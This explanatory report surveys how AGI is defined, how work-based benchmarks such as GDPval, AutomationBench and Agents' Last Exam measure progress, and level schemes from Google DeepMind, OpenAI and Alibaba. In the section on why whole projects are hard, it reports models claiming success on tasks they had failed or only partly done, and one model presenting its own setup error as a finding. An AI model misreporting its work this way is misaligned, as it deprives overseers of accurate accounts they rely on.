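# Defining AGI and the milestones toward it: how definitions are used to track AI progress and to plan

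## What is AGI, and what is a definition of it used for?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which does one kind of task, such as playing chess or recognising faces, and generally needs humans to reprogram it when the task changes. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Beyond this rough description, AGI has no accepted definition or test, although several AI companies have made it their goal, and forecasts, contracts and policies refer to it as if it were an event with a date.

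The choice of definition determines what a forecast about AGI is forecasting and when a promise about AGI falls due. It can also change what officials think they should do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the policy research organisation RAND, describes 2024 wargames in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

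### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper that warned of a new arms race. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They had to be able to replace people in work such as running a mine or planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

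The people who later spread the term did not know of this paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on AI with broad, human-level abilities, under the working title "Real AI". That title seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The existing phrase "strong AI" was less suitable because it implied that all other AI was weak, and because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds.

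Accounts differ slightly on when the term was coined. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-authored, says Legg coined it in 2001. Goertzel remembers "2002 or so". *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) also gives 2002, but credits Goertzel, Legg and the researcher Peter Voss jointly. *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field, says work on the book began in 2001, so the earlier date is at least possible.

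Unlike Gubrud's definition, the book's own emphasised learning and did not mention replacing workers. It required a system to have some self-understanding and self-control, and to be able to learn to solve problems that it did not know about when its makers built it.

For some years the term was used mainly by a small community, which has held its own conferences since 2006. Its members had been through a lean period for AI in the 1990s, when talk of thinking machines could make a researcher look like "a nutcase", as Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind with Demis Hassabis. According to a profile on the website of SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, Hassabis named AGI as the thing to build at a conference in August 2010. By 2018 OpenAI's charter defined AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically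 valuable work". OpenAI's principles of April 2026 put less weight on the term, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), but that September the company suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent.

Over time, the term "AGI" came to mix two separate ideas, generality (the range of things a system can do) and how well the system does them. Musser's example is the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Many people now use "AGI" to mean something closer to superintelligence, which is partly why one expert can think AGI already exists while another thinks it is far off.

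### The five choices in a definition

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that nobody has fixed what measuring "human-level" ability would require, including a standard set of tasks, a rule for adding up abilities and a budget of resources. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds similar gaps in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", which leaves open which humans, which tasks, and with what access and effort. A complete definition has to settle five things.

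Definitions of AGI differ in which humans they compare AI with. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a well-educated adult as the comparison. Some forecasters compare AI with the best professionals in each field, which is a much higher standard.

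**Breadth of tasks.** Hassabis has spoken of "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes this for leaving out physical tasks such as locomotion. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude physical tasks and use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that can do those too.

**How good the performance must be.** A system might have to match the median member of the comparison group or nearly everyone in it. Burnell and colleagues list ten mental faculties and describe both a system above the human median on all ten and a system in the 99th percentile on all ten. The rule for combining results also matters, because a system that fails completely at one faculty can still have a good average but would not meet a requirement to pass every faculty.

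Surveys of AI researchers define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Read strictly, "unaided" excludes a system that needs a person to split a project into steps or restart it when it stalls.

**Whether cost and speed count.** The HLMI wording includes cost, but many definitions do not. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) criticises definitions based on breadth of tasks for counting outputs but not costs. Burnell and colleagues note that a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours, but they measure speed separately from the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and networks.

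An invented system called Larch illustrates how much each choice in a definition affects whether a system counts as AGI. Its makers test it on 100 desk tasks, such as preparing a tax return or fixing a program, and on 20 physical ones, such as changing a tyre. Their definition, in the first row of the table, counts a system as AGI if it does at least as well as the median adult on 90 per cent of the desk tasks, with an operator on hand to help and no limit on cost. Each later row changes one part of that definition and keeps the 90 per cent pass mark.

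| What changes | New requirement | Larch's result | AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The starting definition | 94 of 100 | Yes |
| Which humans | Match the median person who does the task for a living | 58 of 100 | No |
| Breadth | Include the physical tasks | 94 of 120 | No |
| How good | Match the top 1 per cent of adults | 66 of 100 | No |
| Help | Work without the operator | 71 of 100 | No |
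| Cost and speed | Be no dearer and no slower than a person | 83 of 100 | No |

Larch is the same machine in every row. Loosening a requirement can change whether Larch qualifies, just as tightening one can. With a pass mark of 70 per cent, it qualifies even without its operator.

Aguilera Briones similarly tested several definitions against a real claim, that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim could be confirmed only under a definition based on task performance. It was not confirmed under definitions based on psychological test profiles or on learning new skills, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing labour. A single author chose and scored the definitions, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight today. The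 disagreement among them is more robust, because the definitions measure different things.

### Milestones, thresholds, triggers and forecasts

People discussing AGI often mix up several terms, which the Larch example can help distinguish. The definition is the full wording, with all five choices made. A milestone is a described capability or event that marks how far AI has progressed, such as "AI does desk work as well as an ordinary adult". The threshold is the level on some measure at which the milestone counts as reached, here 90 tasks in 100. If Larch's makers had promised to call in outside auditors at 90, the threshold would also be a trigger, because reaching it would require an action. A forecast is a claim about when some system will cross the threshold, or how likely it is to do so by a given date.

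A trigger need not mention AGI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes frontier safety frameworks, in which AI developers set out the safeguards they will apply, as typically consisting of if-then commitments tied to predefined thresholds. Sarma and colleagues also propose triggers for planners who assume that AGI is far off. These planners should revise that assumption if AI systems can independently complete software projects that last several weeks, or if AI has automated more than half of AI research.

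Confusing these terms leads to bad planning. If a law's definition of AGI includes the physical tasks, a government can learn very little about when a duty under that law will begin from a forecast for Larch's starting definition, even though the law and the forecast both use the word AGI.

### What test scores can and cannot show

Many thresholds are based on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. It becomes saturated when the best systems score near the maximum, and it is then no longer useful for telling them apart.

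Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure this with a saturation index. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical noise expected in that gap. If the result is R, the index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when noise could easily explain the whole gap. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the top model scores 95 per cent and the fifth scores 93. By their formula, the noise is about 7.5 percentage points, so R is about 0.27 and the index is about 0.93, which falls in their highest band. Nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks they studied were saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often.

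Akhtar and colleagues draw two distinctions that matter for AGI claims. Models can cluster at a low score, which they call stagnation, and in that case no model has solved the task. Models can also score above humans while their scores still differ enough to rank them, so "human-level" and "saturated" are different findings. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so a definition that names a particular benchmark can quickly become outdated.

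Another difficulty is that averages hide jaggedness, a system's uneven profile of being far above humans at some tasks and below them at others. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI as competent in some areas and error-prone in adjacent ones. It cites a field experiment with management consultants in which AI substantially improved work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. It therefore matters which six desk tasks Larch failed. If they are obscure puzzles, its score of 94 means roughly what it seems to mean. If one of them is remembering what a client said last week, Larch may be unable to do most of the jobs that its score suggests it could.

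A score also depends on the harness, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. The same model can pass a threshold in one harness and miss it in another. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose the parts and because people will use the whole. They admit that this is awkward, since we wouldn't say that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. A question about a historical event, for example, tests searching instead of memory if the system has a search engine. At a minimum, they require that the humans in the comparison get the same tools.

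### Three stages, three dates

Even with a definition, a threshold and a fair test, "when will AGI arrive?" can have more than one answer. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. In the first, some system has the capability, probably inside the company that built it and perhaps without anyone outside knowing. In the second, the capability is deployed in widely used products or workflows. The third begins when society measurably changes, for instance in productivity, employment or the balance of power between states.

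AI researchers usually forecast the first stage, while economists usually forecast the third. An engineer who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

Fifteen years between those dates would not be unusual by historical standards. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will necessarily repeat this delay. Software spreads through the cloud almost at once, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable system might also speed up its own deployment. But a company could hold back a finished system for legal or strategic reasons, which would lengthen the gap between the first stage and the second.

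Which date matters depends on the decision. Safety and security measures have to be timed to the first, since a dangerous capability can do harm long before most people have access to it. Labour and education policy can wait for economic signs, which leave more time to observe and adjust. Sorting forecasts by stage and definition resolves much of the disagreement about AGI, though Sarma and colleagues note that some remains. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

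## What do definitions based on work and economic impact require?

The best-known work-based definition of AGI, from OpenAI's charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Work is an attractive measure because people already divide it into occupations, put a price on it and reject it when it isn't good enough. But almost every phrase in the definition is open to interpretation.

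The term "highly autonomous" doesn't specify how much human help a system may receive. One system might work for a week from a single instruction while another stops every hour for approval, and both are highly autonomous compared with a chatbot. Sarma and colleagues leave autonomy out of their definition to emphasise task performance that researchers can measure. Their definition requires only that AI match or outperform people in most paid or otherwise valuable work, across many fields.

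"Systems" is plural, so it is unclear whether one AI has to do all the work or whether a collection of specialists would count. The choice can make a large difference to a test score. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), a test by the software company Zapier, gave leading models office tasks that involve several applications. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 completed 9.9 per cent of them and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 9.6 per cent, but each failed about 70 per cent of the tasks that the other solved, so together they solved about 16.6 per cent. Counting the pair as one system therefore gives a score two-thirds higher than Claude's alone, although in practice someone would have to know which model to use for each task.

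"Outperform humans" could mean doing work better, faster or more cheaply. A translation that is slightly worse than a professional's but costs almost nothing may still win most of the business. Outperforming also requires more than matching human performance, so a system that exactly matched people at everything would meet Sarma and colleagues' definition but not the charter's.

Much valuable work, such as caring for a relative, is unpaid. Much "economically valuable work" is physical, and many definitions of AGI leave physical work out. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, for example, requires only that an AI match the majority of experts at "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer". Mollick notes that this excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. OpenAI has also used a looser definition that doesn't mention work. In *Our vision for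 the future of AGI*, AGI means "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

### Nine tasks out of ten

The remaining word, "most", presumably means more than half, but a system can pass or fail depending on whether we count tasks or occupations. Suppose an economy has 100 occupations, each made up of ten tasks that take equal time and earn equal pay. An AI system can do nine of the ten tasks in every occupation, but not the tenth, which differs from job to job and might be calming an angry customer or inspecting a damp wall. The system passes easily if we count tasks, because it does 900 out of 1,000, or 90 per cent, but it fails if we count the occupations it can carry out alone, because there are none.

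A second system that did every task in 60 of the occupations and none in the other 40 would score 60 per cent on either count. It would do less of the economy's work than the first system, but it would be the only one of the two to pass on both counts.

An employer can't work out from either count how many people to hire. If the leftover task takes a tenth of the day, one person could in principle do the leftover part of ten jobs, and employment could fall sharply without AI taking over any whole occupation. If the leftover task is checking the other nine, AI may save little labour. Surveys of AI researchers also distinguish between tasks and occupations, using HLMI to refer to every task and full automation of labour (FAOL) to refer to every occupation.

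### Two alternatives: effects and properties

Some writers have tried to avoid these problems by leaving human-level work out of their definitions. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could meet this definition without resembling a person or even being general, for example if it invented a string of world-changing technologies but was useless at most jobs.

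Karnofsky was planning grants for Open Philanthropy, which had to decide whether to spend money on the risks of advanced AI long before the technology existed. For that decision, the size of the consequences mattered more than whether a machine could do everything a human can. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, which was enough to justify starting early.

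An effect on that scale is hard to confirm until it is well under way, so Karnofsky also gave a more specific version, which AI could meet in any of three ways. It could do everything that human scientists do to develop a technology that then drives such a transition. It could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or earned more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at a similar cost to human workers. Or a technology such as AI surveillance or autonomous weapons could become the main driver of the transition. The condition about jobs is close to the charter's definition, but it also specifies the cost, the year and that AI must work unaided.

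Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI, which has picked up a lot of science fiction and hype. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* instead defines "powerful AI" by a list of properties, which it summarizes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It has every tool that a person working remotely has and can take on assignments that last days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owners can run millions of copies, which can work alone or together, each at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed.

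The essay is about what such a system could do and what would limit it. Amodei guesses that it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and asks where more intelligence would stop helping because cells take time to grow or clinical trials take years. This makes "powerful AI" useful for planning what to do once the system exists, such as which trials and approvals to speed up.

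It is also easier to check in advance whether a system has a list of properties than whether it will cause an industrial revolution. But the list has no rule for systems that have most of the properties and lack others. A system might outperform any Nobel laureate at mathematics and still lose track of a two-week project. Whether millions of copies can run also depends on how many chips the owner has, so the same model could qualify as "powerful AI" at one company but not at another.

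### Measuring performance at real work

None of these definitions includes a test. The closest substitutes are benchmarks that use tasks from real jobs, and they range from single documents to something like a trial period in an office.

OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, is one of the simpler tests. According to *DAYJOB* (2026), a later benchmark of professional work, it has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, in the nine sectors that contribute most to the GDP of the United States. Each task asks for a finished product, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Experts in the occupation compare the AI's version with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one. This directly tests whether AI can "outperform humans", at least for quality. In the first results, experts judged the best model's work as good as or better than the human's in just under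 half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2, which is now several generations old.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published a month after GDPval, tests AI agents on whole freelance projects. It contains about 240 jobs that clients had paid for, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis, along with the work the freelancers delivered. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good. In the first results, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. *DAYJOB* still gives that figure in October 2026, although the figure describes the agents of autumn 2025. It is most useful when compared with GDPval's first results, from almost the same time, which were close to 50 per cent on single products.

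Both tests need expensive human graders, and both leave out much of the economy. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *Agents' Last Exam* with 1,490 tasks from 55 fields of work, in industries whose core work is digital. More than 250 experts contributed projects they had already finished, which had often taken days or weeks. The expert's own result is the standard, and a program usually checks the AI's output against it. The program often applies a strict condition first, such as that a cutting tool must not collide with the workpiece, and output that fails this condition scores zero.

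In June 2026, the best combination of model and harness that Sun and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex, earned full credit on 24 per cent of the public tasks. It fully passed 38.1 per cent of the tasks in the easiest of three tiers and none in the hardest. A few other combinations each passed only one of the 38 hardest tasks.

By September the reported scores were higher. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a new model, reports that the model scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam. This figure probably includes partial credit for projects the model didn't fully complete. OpenAI does not label the metric, but it reports 48.7 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whereas Sun and colleagues found that Fable 5 earned full credit on only 22 per cent of the projects. The harness may explain some of that difference, but partial credit seems more likely to explain most of it.

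AutomationBench is less ambiguous because it gives no partial credit. In a typical task, two meetings are booked for the same time. The AI has to find the company's policy on which meeting takes priority, rename the other one to show that it has moved, and post a summary with the right identification numbers to the right channel. The AI works in simulated copies of 47 business applications, has to discover how to operate each one, and gets only the initial instruction. A program then inspects the final state of the applications and checks for things that should not have happened, so that an AI can't pass by emailing everyone in the company. The best score rose from 9.9 per cent in April 2026 to 41.4 per cent in September, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra.

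There is no human score to compare with the 41.4 per cent. Shepard and Salimans confirmed that their tasks were solvable by testing models with a sheet of hints, and compared models only with one another. It is therefore hard to know whether that score is far below what a competent office worker would get or fairly close to what a careless one would.

The research organisation Epoch AI came closest to testing whether models can do a job. Its researchers gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace and Google account, roughly the background information that a new employee would get, and one attempt without help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored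 highest in October, each meeting 65 per cent of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would still have sent back or discarded the work on every task.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. These included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which then held the top two places on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees.

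### Why whole projects are so much harder

Much of the gap between the two scores a month apart, one near 50 per cent and the other 2.5 per cent, comes from who works out what needs to be done before the work starts. In a set of 220 GDPval tasks that OpenAI released, expert graders considered 89 per cent well specified. Somebody had already decided what the client needed, gathered the right files and described the result. In many jobs, this preparation is a large part of what the employer pays for.

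For AutomationBench, Shepard and Salimans tested the same model under different conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, completed 97 per cent of a set of simple chores with explicit instructions, but only 1.5 per cent of the real benchmark. When small models like Haiku were given a hint sheet that named the right functions and gave clues about how to use them, but didn't supply the actual data, they scored around 80 to 100 per cent. So Haiku could carry out the individual actions but mostly couldn't work out which ones the job required.

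The other tests gave similar results. Sun and colleagues found that about three-quarters of one agent's failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach, which they attributed to missing professional knowledge. The models Epoch tested did better at coding and data analysis than at anything requiring judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models.

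That mistake also illustrates how errors build up in longer work. If a project has 20 steps and an AI gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. The odds are better in real projects, because a good worker notices mistakes and goes back to fix them. But the models in the April AutomationBench results were bad at noticing their mistakes. In 72 per cent of Opus 4.7's failures and 91 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, the model reported success. Given a list of 12 emails to process, models would often process only some of them and report the job as done.

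The scoring rule makes the gap look even wider. On the easiest tier of Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 in Codex had an average score of 64.7 per cent but fully passed only 38.1 per cent of tasks. On the hardest tier it averaged 11.2 per cent with no full passes. These results are a real example of the nine-tasks-in-ten problem, in which a system can do a good part of almost everything and still complete very little. Epoch's 65 per cent with no acceptable result is a starker example. Which number matters depends on whether a person is there to finish the work. A system that gets two-thirds of the work right is very useful if that person can fix the rest in ten minutes, but it may not be if they must first find out which third is wrong.

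Another reason is that benchmark makers choose hard tasks. Shepard and Salimans added misleading records and conflicting rules to any task that models found too easy. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Both decisions make sense if the aim is to compare new models, but they mean that a score of 41 or 65 per cent can't be read as the share of office work that AI can do. To judge whether AI can do "most" work, as the charter requires, researchers would need a sample of ordinary work, including the easy parts.

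Even the longest of these projects is shorter than a job. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents run a simulated online business, criticizes other tests for ending as soon as the agent delivers its product. They don't test whether an agent can keep track of hundreds of connected tasks, recover from unexpected problems or use what happened last month to do better this month. A person needs at least some of these abilities to keep a job for long, even if they can write an excellent report.

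### Ability, adoption and a changing economy

Critics argue that work-based definitions don't separate what AI can do from what businesses have adopted, and that the standard for AGI changes as the economy does.

The wording of OpenAI's charter mostly avoids confusing ability with adoption. "Outperform" refers to ability, so a system that outperformed humans as the charter describes would count as AGI even if OpenAI never released it. The criticism applies more to financial measures of AGI, such as the $100 billion profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on, because profits depend on prices, competitors and marketing as well as on what the system can do. Karnofsky intended his definition of transformative AI to depend on adoption, which makes it more useful to a government planning for unemployment than to one worried about a dangerous system in a laboratory.

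The moving target is a more serious problem for the charter. Suppose AI learns to do the work that earns 60 of every 100 dollars in wages, and so meets the definition by doing most economically valuable work. Competition then cuts the price of that work by 90 per cent, while people buy the same amount of it. The work AI can do is now worth 6 dollars and the work only people can do is still worth 40, so AI's share has fallen to 6 out of 46, or 13 per cent. AI can still do everything it could before, but it no longer meets the definition. If people also move into new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, its share falls further. Read this way, the definition could keep AGI permanently out of reach because of AI's own success.

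The best reply is to fix the list of work and date it, as Karnofsky did with the jobs of 2016. Researchers can then test AI on that list directly, regardless of how prices have changed since. However, a fixed list becomes outdated. Most Americans worked on farms in 1800, so a list from that year would today mainly measure farm machinery rather than general intelligence. A planner would do better to use a recent list, keep it long enough to see a trend, and report results on both the old and new lists whenever it changes.

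Researchers also disagree about whether a list should represent the whole economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, who sell research on the AI industry and have built a rival benchmark, think it was wrong to choose the fields in GDPval and Agents' Last Exam by share of GDP or from a government list of occupations. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), they argue that AI's effects are very uneven and that many tasks already don't justify the price of a model like Fable 5.2. Their test covers 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design and cybersecurity, and omits government and real estate. That is a reasonable way to follow the most advanced models, but it leaves out too much economically valuable work to show whether AI outperforms humans at most of it.

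Separating ability from adoption completely would be a mistake, though. A business may stop using a highly rated AI because its managers are slow to adapt, or because the AI has a failing that no benchmark detected. Hong and colleagues suggest that such failings may be one reason why AI's economic impact has lagged behind its test scores, since work that meets 65 per cent of the requirements still needs a person to check and repair it. Their evidence comes from 11 tasks at one research organisation, so it can't show how much of the lag these failings explain. It does give a reason to expect adoption to come in jumps, because an employer gains little from an AI that is nearly good enough at a task, but may hand over the whole task once the AI is good enough.

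## Can progress toward AGI be graded in levels?

A single threshold for AGI doesn't distinguish between systems that fall below it, even if one can barely hold a conversation and another can do most of an accountant's job. Levels are an attempt to record that difference. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known scheme, which grades AI systems by how well they perform, how wide a range of tasks they cover and how independently they work. OpenAI and the Chinese technology company Alibaba have their own scales, which rank quite different things.

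### Google DeepMind's grid

Morris and colleagues started from nine existing ideas of AGI, including the Turing test and OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so an AGI need not be conscious or think like a person. It should require both generality and performance, because a chatbot that attempts everything and is often wrong is general but not good enough. It should leave out physical tasks but include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

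The remaining principles mostly affect testing. It is enough to show that a system can do the tasks, even if no one has deployed it. This avoids confusing ability with adoption, as profit-based definitions do. The tasks should resemble real ones that people value, even if those are harder to score than an exam. A definition should also describe the path to AGI as well as AGI itself.

The result is a grid whose rows are levels of performance. Its columns separate narrow systems, which do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills.

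| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
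| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess) | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures) | None; this would be ASI |

A general system reaches a level by meeting its standard on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some. From level 2 upward, the system is compared on each task with adults who already have the skill, so its English is compared with that of fluent, literate adults and its programming with that of programmers. This is more demanding than the word "competent" suggests. Hardly anyone has most of the skills that people can have, let alone at the median level for skilled adults, so perhaps no human would qualify as Competent AGI, depending on the tasks chosen.

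In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple programs, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, which made them "Emerging AGI" (level 1) overall. The levels put rival definitions of AGI on one scale, though this label is easy to misread as a claim that AGI had arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the chatbots of 2023 already were AGI, which fits level 1. Legg's idea of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do fits level 2, and the definition in OpenAI's charter fits level 4. People who hold these three views could agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

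A separate scale describes autonomy. At level 0 a human does everything. At level 1 the AI is a tool, such as a grammar checker, and at level 2 it is a consultant that takes on a substantial role when asked, for instance by summarising documents. At level 3 it is a collaborator that shares the work equally, at level 4 an expert that leads while a person gives feedback, and at level 5 an agent that works fully autonomously. Better performance makes more autonomy practical, but people can still choose a lower level. Morris and colleagues thought that Emerging AGI would probably be good enough to act as a consultant, where the main risk is that people trust it too much. They expected a full agent to require Exceptional AGI or ASI, and associated it with the risks of misalignment and concentration of power.

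### Placing an uneven system

Larch, the hypothetical system described earlier, did 94 of its 100 desk tasks at least as well as the median adult, and 58 at least as well as the median professional who does the task. Suppose it also reached the 99th percentile of those professionals on 12 tasks, and that one of the six tasks it failed was learning a new procedure from a colleague's explanation. The rules support several grades for it.

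If "most tasks" means more than half, Larch is Competent AGI, because it reaches that level on 58 tasks. But Morris and colleagues also discuss requiring a fixed share of tasks. They give 90 per cent as an example and don't choose a number, but they expect the right one to be "a very high percentage". At 90 per cent, Larch is only Emerging AGI, the level it reaches on 94 tasks. They also write that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. By that test, Larch's six failures could rule out even Emerging AGI.

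Larch's failure to learn a new procedure also makes it hard to place in the grid. Morris and colleagues call this kind of ability a prerequisite for generality, but they leave open whether a system must always pass tests of it. If it must, Larch doesn't belong in the general column. It doesn't fit the narrow column either, because 94 varied desk tasks are hardly a clearly scoped set.

*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a column between narrow and general for "specialized generalists", and gives Med-Gemini, a medical version of Google's Gemini, as an example. The column would suit Larch if its 12 best tasks all belonged to one profession, but would be less helpful if they were spread across several, as a jagged system's strengths often are.

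Even a narrow system can be hard to grade. Morris and colleagues graded OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it made better pictures than most people can draw. But their threshold for Expert is the 90th percentile of people who have the skill, so they should have compared it with people who can draw well. The grade also depends on the user. Morris and colleagues thought that DALL-E 2 might be only Competent in practice, because most users found it too hard to write good prompts.

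"Levels of AGI" recommends that the documentation for a new model describe its mixture of levels across tasks. For most decisions, that description would be more useful than the overall grade. An employer who wants help with contracts needs to know how well Larch handles contracts, which the grade "Emerging AGI" doesn't show.

### OpenAI's stages and Alibaba's roadmap

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-stage scale. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the stages as chatbots, which can converse; reasoners, which can solve problems at a human level; agents, which can take actions; innovators, which can aid in invention; and organisations, which can do the work of an organisation. A reprint of the Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore adds that an agent could spend several days acting for a user.

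The stages resemble a list of product types more than levels of one ability. "Reasoner" describes a skill, "agent" describes independence, and "organisation" describes the amount and variety of work. None of them has a published test, and their short descriptions are open to interpretation. A system that books a restaurant table "can take actions", but that falls far short of doing several days of work. The word "agent" is also ambiguous. Lassiter and Bent (2026) find in *Defining AI Agents* that researchers use it both for systems that only call tools and for systems that pursue long objectives independently.

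AGI is not one of OpenAI's five levels. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, found this odd because the company's mission is to build AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, may have seen the omission as an advantage. In a January 2025 interview quoted by the newsletter Enlightened Spectator, he called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said that some people would apply it to each of the five levels.

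OpenAI has used its levels mainly for communication. It wrote in a post, quoted by 311 Institute, that they are meant "to help us and stakeholders categorize and track AI progress". According to Quartz, OpenAI's leaders could change the levels in response to employees, investors and the board. That is reasonable for a work in progress, but it makes the levels a poor basis for an outside commitment, because OpenAI can change the standard it is measured against.

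Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a three-stage roadmap to artificial superintelligence (ASI) in September 2025. In the English transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, the first stage is the "emergence of intelligence", in which models learn from human-written text. In the second, "autonomous action", they assist people by using tools to carry out complex tasks. In the third, "self-iteration", they surpass people by learning from raw data about the physical world and improving their own training.

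Models in the second stage differ from those in the first because they can act, not because they are more skilled. Wu thought that first-stage models were already approaching the best humans, and pointed to gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Wu argued that the stages come in this order because AI reaches more real-world data as it acts in more places, and it needs those data to go beyond what humans already know. The roadmap is therefore a prediction about how AI will develop, and it could be wrong, for example if models learned to improve their own training without much data from the physical world.

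Wu used the roadmap to explain Alibaba's spending. TechNode (2025) reports that it came with a three-year plan to spend 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, on AI infrastructure and a prediction that only five or six cloud platforms would dominate worldwide. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so a roadmap in which every stage needs more of it also promotes the company's business.

### Where the companies say they are

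Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a new placement of AI systems on its levels since 2023. Morris and colleagues revised their paper in September 2025 and renamed level 4, formerly "Virtuoso", but kept the chatbots of 2023 as their examples of Emerging AGI. In 2026 Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, described the levels as a first step and proposed measuring mental faculties instead.

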